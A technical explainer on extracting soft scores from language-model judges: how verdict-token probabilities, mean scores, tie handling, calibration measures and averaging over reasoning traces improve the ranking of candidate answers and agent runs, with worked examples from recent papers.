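# Extracting soft scores from chain-of-thought outputs to rank candidates

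## Why a verdict is not enough to rank candidates

Language models now grade much of what other language models write. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating such models, and developers also use it to reorder search results and train new models. The grading model, called the judge, reads a candidate, which may be an answer, a passage or the record of an agent's work. It often writes out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then states a verdict such as "yes" or "4 out of 5". A soft score is a number extracted from the same output that is fine enough to separate candidates with the same verdict.

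Suppose a judge reads two draft answers to the same question and gives each 4 out of 5. These scores are enough for a user who only wants to know whether both drafts are acceptable, but they don't help a user who must choose one to send.

Breaking ties at random can lower the quality of the selected candidate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that separates them correctly selects the 0.90 candidate. If the judge gives all four the same top score, a random pick has an average quality of about 0.74.

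### How often judges tie

Ties are common, and a wider scale does not reliably remove them. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. About 67% of pairs tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the highest score. Picking the top-scored answer, with ties broken at random, captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, as measured by stored reference scores that are themselves only a proxy for quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested a wider scale directly. Moving from 9 points to 99 cut the share of tied verdicts from 35% to 24% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B but raised it slightly for GPT-4o, from 17% to 20%.

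Ties are common partly because judges rate generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Ratings crowded near the top of the scale, and some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties.

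A judge may tie two candidates because it fails to distinguish them or because the number it prints is too coarse to show the difference, and there is evidence for both. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had tied although their reference scores differed, and asked GPT-5 to compare each pair directly. It chose one in 97.9% of cases and was right in 78.5%, so rounding had discarded a good deal of information. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that four models comparing search passages treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one in nearly a third of cases, though they were right at least 85% of the time when they picked a winner. Extracting a finer score from the output will not help when the model has missed the difference altogether.

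The problem dates from the start of LLM judging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and showed that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A few months earlier, in *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had asked GPT models to rate summaries and dialogue. They found that one digit usually dominated and that the models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so they weighted each possible score by its probability. G-Eval's "chain of thought" was a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote from the task description without seeing any candidate, unlike a modern reasoning trace. The model then filled in a form that asked only for scores.

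### Where the finer number matters

The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the best, as in Landesberg's experiment. Search engines do something similar when a fast first stage fetches, say, 100 passages and a slower model, the reranker, orders them.

Agent runs are harder to rank because each candidate is a long record of commands and results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and calculated that always choosing the best run would solve 98.9% of the tasks. An ordinary judge with discrete scores tied on 27% of comparisons between runs, and these ties prevent it from achieving much of the possible gain from selection.

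Scores also serve as rewards in training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. If every answer gets a 4, the scores provide no training signal. Kwok and colleagues used their continuous scores as a GRPO reward on mathematics problems and report about 1.1 times the sample efficiency.

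### From logits to a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u, and T is the temperature. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a second run may give a different token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

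Now take the score position, the point in the output where the judge generates its verdict. Let the logits for the first draft be 0 for "3", 2 for "4" and 1.5 for "5", with everything else negligible. For the second draft, swap the logits of "3" and "5". At temperature 1 the probabilities are:

| | "3" | "4" | "5" | Greedy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8% | 57% | 35% | 4 |
| Second draft | 35% | 57% | 8% | 4 |

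The first draft came close to a 5 and the second close to a 3, but greedy decoding prints "4" for both. The mean score, which averages the permitted scores weighted by these probabilities, preserves the difference. Such differences are informative. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in a pair, the mean identified the human-preferred answer with 72% accuracy.

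Sampling the verdict would break some ties, but at random. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings per response at temperature 0.7, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%.

Each token a judge writes in its reasoning trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the probabilities of its verdict depend on the trace as well as the prompt and the candidate. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for a reranker that answers "true" or "false" to whether a passage is relevant to a query. The score is the softmax probability of "true" against "false" with or without reasoning, but reasoning makes the two logits depend on the trace in addition to the query and the passage.

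The trace gives the model room for intermediate work, such as redoing a calculation. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, in both orders of presentation. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked it to reason first, and in 3 when it was given a reference solution. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers it was shown. This was a tiny test of an old model, but the mechanism is general. The drawback is general too, because once a trace has ended in "this deserves a 4", the probabilities at the score position may have little gradation left in them.

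### One candidate, two, or many

A pointwise judge scores one candidate at a time. A pairwise judge sees two and either picks the better one or scores both. A listwise judge sees the whole set and returns an order. Judging 20 candidates takes 20 pointwise calls. Comparing every pair takes 190 calls, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Listwise judging takes one call, but the prompt must hold all 20 candidates.

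Pairwise judging can reduce ties. Landesberg found that on 7,000 matched pairs, where the task was to choose the better of two candidates, it cut GPT-5's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when the task was to choose the best of four and token use was strictly accounted for, full pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

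A forced choice can also create a preference where little or none exists. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes repeating identical comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The preferred answer flipped 13.6% of the time on average, while the same models' pointwise scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 on a 10-point scale. Irrelevant features also distort pairwise choices more than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features that judges tend to like to weaker answers, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

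Judges can also have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first (or second). In a 2023 test on deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 65% of cases. Some newer models still have this bias. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, two that companies use in production had severe position bias even though they repeated their own judgements almost perfectly. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Listwise judging is also affected. With GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues got their most accurate listwise results by asking directly for the sorted list, but that prompt also showed the most position bias of the listwise formats they tried.

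A pointwise judge with a soft score is appealing because it takes little compute, can't be biased by the order of candidates, and produces far fewer ties than the printed verdict, though this doesn't make it the one right format.

### Measuring a score

This field mostly uses five measures. NDCG@10 is normalised discounted cumulative gain computed over the first ten results. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

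| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs where the better candidate scores higher; a tie earns half a point | 4 pairs right, 1 wrong, 5 tied: (4 + 2.5) / 10 = 65% |
| NDCG@10 | Divide each result's relevance grade by log2(rank + 1), add up the first ten, divide by the total for the best possible order | A grade-2 passage ranked above a grade-3 passage: (2 + 1.89) / (3 + 1.26) = 0.91 |
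| AUROC | Chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one; a tie counts half | Correct at 0.9 and 0.6, incorrect at 0.7 and 0.2: 3 of 4 pairs in order, 0.75 |
| Brier score | Mean squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not); lower is better | 0.8 for a correct answer, 0.4 for an incorrect one: (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10 |
| Expected calibration error | Group similar scores into bins, take the gap between mean score and share correct in each, average by bin size; lower is better | Ten answers at 0.9 with six correct, ten at 0.2 with two correct: (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15 |

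How ties are counted can greatly change a judge's score. The judge in the first row reaches 65% with credit for ties, but puts only four pairs in ten in the right order. Leaving ties out can raise the score further. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs it did not tie, but its agreement was 55.2% when ties got half credit. The choice of correlation coefficient also matters. G-Eval's whole-number scores beat its probability-weighted ones on Kendall's tau (0.446 against 0.418) but lost on Spearman's rho (0.502 against 0.514). Liu and colleagues attribute the higher tau to the many ties.

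Pooling candidates from different prompts can also make a judge look better at ranking than it is. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge whose scores reflect this will correlate with the reference even if it can't choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test set raised the overall correlation to 0.82, though the judge and the hard pairs were the same.

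Raw agreement has a similar flaw. Two raters who each say "good" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so 90% observed agreement becomes a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 points below exact agreement.

### Good order, bad probabilities

Pairwise accuracy, NDCG and AUROC measure ranking quality, and only the order of the scores affects them. Expected calibration error measures calibration, which is the match between a score read as a probability and how often the judgement is right. The Brier score mixes the two. Four candidates are enough to pull them apart. A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and two judges state the probability that each is correct:

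| | A | B | C | D | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Second judge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first judge ranks the candidates perfectly but is very overconfident. The second is perfectly calibrated on this set and has the better Brier score, but it is useless for choosing between candidates. The first judge is therefore the better choice for picking one answer, but not for publishing every answer that scores above 0.5, because C and D would be published too.

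Better calibration does not necessarily lead to better choices. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores can correct the probabilities, but it does not change the order of the candidates. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges with an order-preserving method, their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from selection changed by only −0.3 percentage points. Classifying candidates as relevant or irrelevant is also a separate skill from ranking them. When Jedidi and colleagues turned off reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter reranker, it became generally worse at classifying relevance but better at ranking.

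Anyone with labelled data can thus check whether a soft score puts candidates in the right order. None of these measures tests whether the reasoning above the verdict explains the score, a property that researchers call faithfulness, because they use only the scores and the labels. A judge that wrote the same stock paragraph before every verdict could still reach an AUROC of 1.

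## Reading a score from the probabilities of the verdict token

The most direct way to get a soft score is to compute it from the probabilities at the score position, which takes five steps:

1. Fix the output format so that the verdict is a single token after a set phrase, as in "Score: 4".
2. Find the score position in the output.
3. Collect the probabilities of the permitted tokens there.
4. Divide each one by their sum, so that they add up to one.
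5. Average the permitted scores, weighted by these probabilities.

For a yes/no verdict, with probabilities p and logits z at temperature 1, the score is:

s = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(yes) − z(no))))

For a scale from 1 to K, it is:

q(k) = p(k) / (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(K))

mean score = 1·q(1) + 2·q(2) + … + K·q(K)

This is G-Eval's probability weighting, and the yes/no formula is a special case that counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. When p(yes) is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, the difference z(yes) − z(no) still ranks candidates in the order that the unrounded probabilities would give.

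Step 4 matters because some probability goes to tokens that are not verdicts, such as an asterisk or the word "four". If these tokens get 10% of the probability for one candidate and none for another, the first candidate's unnormalised mean is 10% too low for a reason unrelated to its quality.

The temperature used to compute the probabilities should be the same for every candidate. Changing it for all of them cannot reorder yes/no scores, but it can reorder mean scores on a longer scale. Suppose one candidate has 51% of the probability on "4" and 49% on "1", and another has all of it on "3". At temperature 1 the means are 2.53 and 3, so the second candidate ranks higher. As the temperature approaches zero, the first mean approaches 4 and the order reverses.

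### Finding the score position

The score token is easy to find when the judge writes only a score. For open models judging without reasoning, Wang and colleagues prefilled the reply with a phrase such as "Rating A:", so the next token was the rating.

A reasoning trace makes this harder because it contains digits of its own, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, dealt with this problem in three judges that rate answers about images from 1 to 5. Their prompt asked for a last line of the form "Score: X", and their program tried three rules in order:

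- Take the first digit from 1 to 5 after "Score:".
- Failing that, take a rating digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating".
- Failing that, take the last digit from 1 to 5 anywhere in the output.

The first rule worked for at least 95% of outputs from two of the judges. About 1% of the traces from the third, a reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4, needed the last rule. The researchers checked 300 outputs by hand and found no mistakes, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

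When the expected format was missing, Wang and colleagues instead fell back on the last position where the permitted verdicts together held more than half of the probability. Both fallbacks can go wrong on an output that ends "4 out of 5", because the last digit is the top of the scale. Nearly all the probability at that position is on "5", so the judge appears to give full marks to every candidate it scores in this format. A prompt that forbids any text after the verdict avoids this.

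Spaces cause a smaller problem. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have one token for "4" and another for "4" with a space in front. Kumar and colleagues removed the spaces before matching. If both forms appear at the score position, their probabilities should be added, since both forms express the same verdict.

Long scales are also a problem because a tokenizer may split "17" into "1" and "7". The probability of "1" then covers the score 1 and everything from 10 to 19. The probability of 17 is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "7" after "1". One output gives the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit that the judge printed, so the full distribution takes an extra pass for each of the other first digits. Kwok and colleagues avoided this by using letters for their 20 levels and converting them to numbers afterwards.

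The same dependence arises when a judge scores two candidates in one output, because the probabilities of the second score depend on the first score printed. Wang and colleagues note that computing the joint distribution would require inserting every possible first score in turn. They instead used only the printed first score and ran each pair in both orders.

### Missing probabilities and unreadable verdicts

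Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens at each position, and the OpenAI and Google interfaces in these experiments returned 20. This cutoff hardly matters on a five-point scale. Kumar and colleagues found a rating token missing from the list in fewer than 0.5% of outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave each missing token a probability of 0.00001. The true probability may be higher, but it cannot exceed that of the least probable token on the list, which limits the error.

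On a 99-point scale, the loss can be substantial. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o judged without reasoning, the scores among the 20 listed tokens held only 88% of the probability on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a verified better answer, and 90% on MT-Bench. With reasoning, they held over 99%. Renormalising makes the probabilities of the listed scores sum to one, but it doesn't recover the missing probability, which may lie mostly at one end of the scale and so bias the result.

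Sometimes the output contains no readable verdict. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether students' answers were correct. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, 13 of the 16 gave a readable verdict more than 99% of the time, but the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, did so only 95.3% of the time. A tight token limit can cut off the output before the verdict. Laddha and colleagues excluded three models from their ten-token test because those models always reason first and would have used up all ten tokens doing so.

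Wang and colleagues gave unreadable outputs the minimum score of 1, but running the judge again is safer when the aim is to pick the best candidate. If each verdict independently has a 4.7% chance of being unreadable, a set of 20 candidates has a 62% chance of containing at least one unreadable verdict, and a score of 1 would send that candidate to the bottom however good it was.

### Comparing two score distributions

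Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to two answers on a five-point scale:

| | "3" | "4" | "5" | Printed verdict | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.80 |

The mean for A is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.25 = 4.20. The same sum for B gives 3.80.

Another method is the probability of superiority, which compares one score drawn independently from each distribution. Wang and colleagues define it as the probability that A's score is higher minus the probability that B's is higher. A's score is higher if the draws are 4 and 3, 5 and 3, or 5 and 4, which has a probability of 0.175 + 0.0625 + 0.175 = 0.4125. B's score is higher with a probability of 0.035 + 0.0025 + 0.035 = 0.0725, and the scores are equal with a probability of 0.515. The probability of superiority is therefore 0.4125 − 0.0725 = 0.34. It ranges from −1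 to 1, so despite its name it is not a probability.

The mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, while the probability of superiority uses only the order of the levels. But the mean gives every candidate its own number, so it always produces a consistent ranking. The probability of superiority compares pairs, so it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles are rare in practice. They occurred in at most 0.6% of triples in Wang and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench.

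The risk-averse mean penalises a candidate for the chance that it deserves a low score. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which measures how far the distribution extends below its mean:

risk-averse mean = mean − √(Σ q(k) · max(mean − k, 0)²)

For A, the sum under the root is 0.05 × 1.2² + 0.70 × 0.2² = 0.10, so the penalty is 0.32 and the result is 3.88. For B, the penalty is 0.40 and the result is 3.40. A still ranks above B, but the penalty can reverse the order when one candidate's score is much less certain. An answer with equal chances of "3" and "5" has a mean of 4.0, which ranks it above an answer with 10% on "3" and 90% on "4", whose mean is 3.9. The penalty lowers the first to 3.29 and the second to 3.62, so the second then ranks higher.

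### The mean against the printed verdict

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the verdict from greedy decoding. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Each judge scored answers on a nine-point scale, both singly and in pairs, and also stated which of two answers it preferred. The judges did each task with and without writing a short explanation first. The data were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, in four categories, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous.

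The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because the same judges and answers appear many times, but the direction is clear. The results for single answers on RewardBench are below, with accuracy first (ties earn half a point) and the Brier score in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4o, after reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, after reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning |
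|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed verdict | 85.1% (0.116) | 84.0% (0.118) | 69.6% (0.237) | 72.2% (0.192) |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.1% (0.116) | 85.2% (0.109) | 70.1% (0.238) | 75.0% (0.186) |
| Mean | 87.4% (0.099) | 88.0% (0.102) | 72.7% (0.198) | 79.3% (0.155) |
| Risk-averse mean | 87.4% (0.099) | 88.4% (0.100) | 72.7% (0.200) | 79.9% (0.152) |
| Probability of superiority | 87.4% (0.106) | 87.8% (0.096) | 72.8% (0.216) | 78.9% (0.161) |

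The mean beats the printed verdict in every column. Its advantage is smaller after reasoning, which narrows the score distribution. The three graded methods are within about one point of each other in accuracy, so the plain mean is a sensible default. The risk-averse mean did slightly better for judges that did not reason, and it may suit tasks where a bad choice does more harm than a mediocre one, though these experiments did not test that.

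Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of them. Since a tie already counts as half correct, this should add about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points, close to the measured gain of 4.0. After reasoning, 13% of pairs tied and the mean was right on 64% of them, which accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3 points gained. On pairs that did not tie, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The gain from breaking ties also explains why rounding the mean loses most of the benefit.

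The case for the mean is weaker when the judge sees both answers together. When GPT-4o scored answers in pairs without reasoning, the mean raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.6%. The gains were larger when judges stated a preference, but that comparison also changed how Wang and colleagues combined the two orders of presentation. They chose a winner in each order and then combined the results for the printed verdict, whereas for the mean they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner.

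Averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders before choosing a verdict can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. Choosing a verdict in each order gives one win to each answer, but the average is 65%, so answer A wins. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned first and could also declare a tie, averaging before choosing raised the accuracy of the most probable verdict from 56.7% to 73.1%. Using the mean instead of the most probable verdict gave 73.2%, so most of the gain came from averaging early.

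The mean also adds less when almost all of the probability is on one score. Kumar and colleagues found that the top score held more than 99% of the probability in 26% of cases for LLaVA-Critic-7B, 43% for Phi-4 and 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In such cases the mean on a five-point scale is within 0.04 of the printed score, so rounding it to one decimal place would bring back many of the ties.

The small differences that remain may still be useful. Kumar and colleagues used the log-probabilities of the five scores to predict a range for the human rating. The ranges were narrowest for Gemini, the judge with the most concentrated distributions, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the relative sizes of even tiny probabilities carry information. But Gemini's printed scores also had the highest correlation with the human ratings (0.46, against 0.40 and 0.30), which alone could explain the narrower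 ranges.

### How many levels the scale should have

Judges use long scales unevenly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason and then rate MT-Bench answers on a 99-point scale. It put an average probability of 0.036 on each multiple of five, but only 0.002 on each adjacent number.

Their accuracy results for the longer scale are mixed. Going from 9 levels to 99 raised the accuracy of Llama's mean from 72.7% to 75.9% after reasoning and left it at 79.3% without reasoning. The accuracy of GPT-4o's mean stayed at 87.4% after reasoning. Without reasoning, it fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and the 20-token limit also cut off part of the distribution in that setting. The longer scale is more clearly useful when scores must be whole numbers. For GPT-4o without reasoning, going from 9 levels to 99 reduced the share of pairs tied after rounding the mean from 16% to 3%, and raised the rounded mean's accuracy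 from 85.2% to 86.5%.

A yes/no verdict is the other extreme, and its probability can saturate. Kwok and colleagues compared their 20-level mean with TOPReward, which scores a robot's progress by the probability of the token "True". They used a Qwen 3.6 model for both and measured whether the score rose during each of 500 robot runs. The rank correlation between time and score was 0.97 for the mean and 0.57 for TOPReward, which often reached a probability of 1.0 almost immediately and could not rise further. The mean also combined five evaluations, so the number of levels was not the only difference between the methods.

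Kwok and colleagues also tested granularity on command-line agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging 200 runs sampled from Terminal-Bench V2. They report that accuracy at telling successful runs from failed ones rose from 73.1% at a granularity of 1 to 77.5% at 20. The lowest setting probably used only the most probable token, because a scale with one level could not rank anything and they elsewhere describe granularity as the number of token logits they extract. If so, the experiment mainly compares using one probability with using all 20, and is weaker evidence about the best length for a scale.

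The paper attributes the gain to a better signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score gap between successful and failed runs divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799, which seems too small an increase to explain the result. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the expected accuracy is Φ(ratio), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy would then rise from 78.1% to 78.8%, a gain of 0.7 points, but the paper reports a gain of 4.4. A gain of 4.4 points from 73.1% would need the ratio to rise by about 0.14, nearly six times as much as it did.

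The gaps may be far from normal, and chance may play a part in a sample of this size. The treatment of ties is another possible explanation. Kwok and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the successful run gets the higher score, so a tie apparently gets no credit. Their discrete judge still tied on 5.5% of comparisons after averaging 16 evaluations. If the coarsest setting tied about as often, and the finer score resolved three quarters of those ties correctly, accuracy would rise by about 4 points with little change in the ratio. If ties got half credit, resolving them would add only 1.4 points.

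### Breaking ties also creates errors

In an example from Kwok and colleagues, the same judge compared one pair of agent runs 100 times. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The failed agent gave up on the original query, ran it on a modified copy of the database instead, and never made a valid comparison. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably noticed the flaw but described the difference in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner".

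| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed verdict, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Mean, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Mean, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The mean on five levels chose correctly in 69 of 100 runs, nearly six times as often as the printed verdict, which was correct in 12 and tied in 88. If ties get half credit, the mean still leads by 13 points, but it made 31 mistakes where the printed verdict made none. If the 12 correct choices stayed correct, the mean resolved the 88 ties with 57 right and 31 wrong, or 65% accuracy. The further rise from 69 to 77 is within the range of chance for 100 runs, and repeating one chosen pair does not show how the methods compare on others.

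Breaking ties can lower accuracy. On 456 difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, Mistral-7B, when it stated a preference after reasoning, scored 51.0% with its printed verdicts and 39.3% with the probability-weighted mean. A tie earns half a point, so breaking ties lowers accuracy when the judge leans towards the worse answer more often than the better one.

Whether a tie is better than a guess therefore depends on whether the user can check further before choosing. A user who must submit one answer immediately loses nothing by using the mean, as long as it is right more than half the time on tied pairs. If the user can instead run a test or ask a stronger judge, they may prefer to know that the first judge barely separated the candidates. A soft score allows this too, because the user can set a margin on labelled examples and treat any smaller gap as a tie.

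### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some models' public interfaces do not return token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples. A user can sample such a model's verdict repeatedly, or pass its reasoning to another model whose probabilities are available.

Kwok and colleagues tested the second option on pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. GPT-5.5 first compared the two runs in writing and scored each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then received the task, both runs and GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the researchers computed the mean score from the probabilities Gemini assigned to each level of a 20-level scale. They report 80.1% accuracy with one evaluation per pair, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's printed scores.

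Ties again account for the difference. The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the successful run scored strictly higher, and GPT-5.5's printed scores tied on 10.9% of pairs. Half credit changes the comparison:

| | One evaluation, as reported | One evaluation, half credit for ties | 16 evaluations, as reported | 16 evaluations, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's printed scores | 74.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 81.6% |
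| Gemini's mean after reading GPT-5.5's reasoning | 80.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.5's printed scores are then slightly more accurate, and the same holds for 2, 4 and 8 evaluations. The workaround removed every tie, but on these pairs it was no more accurate overall than breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random.

GPT-5.5's reasoning improved Gemini's judgement. With one evaluation, Gemini reached 74.7% on this set of pairs using its own reasoning and 80.1% using GPT-5.5's. Neither figure involves ties, so the rule for counting them cannot explain the gain. The method therefore gives a user roughly the accuracy of the stronger model and a graded score, but it requires a second model to read both runs.

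That score reflects Gemini's certainty after reading the reasoning. GPT-5.5, which wrote the reasoning, may have been more or less certain. It might have been almost evenly split between a 6 and a 7 and still have written a confident paragraph, which is all Gemini receives from it. Gemini also sees the runs themselves and can reach a different conclusion. Replacing Gemini with another model could change the scores even if GPT-5.5's reasoning stayed the same, so anyone who uses this method needs to test the two models together.

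## Averaging over several reasoning traces and criteria

When Gemini scored agent runs after reading GPT-5.5's reasoning, its probabilities depended on the particular paragraph GPT-5.5 had written. A judge that reads its own reasoning has the same problem, because it writes only one of many possible traces. On a second run, the trace may mention a different flaw and lead to a very different score.

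A high probability after a reasoning trace partly reflects which answer the trace happened to reach. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on maths questions about images. As the model reasoned, the probability of its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

*CALIBER* (2026) draws a useful distinction for models that state confidence in their own answers. Confidence stated before reasoning should estimate how often the model would solve the problem across all its possible attempts, while confidence stated afterwards should estimate whether one particular answer is right. A ranking also needs a number that covers all possible attempts, because a candidate's score should not depend on which trace the judge happened to write. For a candidate x, that number is:

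s(x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(yes | x, r)

The sum runs over every trace r that the judge could write, p(r | x) is the probability that it writes that one, and p(yes | x, r) is the probability of "yes" at the score position after it. The result is the probability that a fresh run of the judge ends in "yes". Nobody can compute the sum directly, since even a 200-token trace has more possible versions than a computer could list. But a judge that samples its traces already produces each one with the right probability, so a plain average over K sampled traces estimates the sum:

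s(x) ≈ (1/K) · [p(yes | x, r₁) + p(yes | x, r₂) + … + p(yes | x, r_K)]

Trace averaging samples K reasoning traces for each candidate, computes p(yes) after each trace, and averages the results. On a scale with more than two points, the probability-weighted mean score after each trace replaces p(yes). The estimate is unbiased even with one trace, and extra traces only make it less noisy. The traces must be independent samples, drawn at the same temperature for every candidate. Greedy decoding is unsuitable because it would normally return the same trace K times.

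### Two candidates with the same average

Suppose a judge writes three traces about each of two candidates:

| | p(yes) after each trace | Mean | Variance between traces | Variance within traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.190 | 0.032 |
| Second candidate | 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.667 | 0.001 | 0.222 |

The last two columns come from counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The variance of a verdict drawn from one of these traces at random is then m(1 − m), where m is the mean. That is 0.222 for both candidates, and it splits exactly into two parts:

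m(1 − m) = (1/K) · Σ (pᵢ − m)² + (1/K) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term measures how much the traces disagree. The second measures how undecided the judge still is once a trace is finished.

For the first candidate, nearly all the variance is between traces. Two traces end in near-certain approval and one in rejection. The standard error of the mean is about 0.31, so 0.667 is a very imprecise estimate. A user should sample more traces and read the dissenting one, which may contain a valid objection. The second candidate's mean has a standard error of about 0.02, so a hundred more traces would probably leave it close to 0.667. Here the uncertainty is within each trace, and reducing it would require a better judge or new information, such as a reference solution or a test result.

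Three traces also may not reveal a disagreement. If a third of the judge's traces end in rejection of the first candidate, there is a 30% chance that three sampled traces all end in approval. The candidate would then score about 0.98, with no sign that other traces would have rejected it.

The same split works for other sources of variation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rewordings of the prompt. The paper describes two judges that each pick candidate A half the time overall. The first does so under every wording, while the second always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the rest. Repeating a single prompt would make the second judge look perfectly consistent.

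In measurements of several judges, the main source of disagreement varied by judge. Randomness between repeated calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement in a Qwen3.6 judge and 89% in GPT-OSS, but the order of the two candidates was the largest source for Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating a prompt should help the Qwen judge and GPT-OSS most. For the other two, swapping the order is a better use of a second call.

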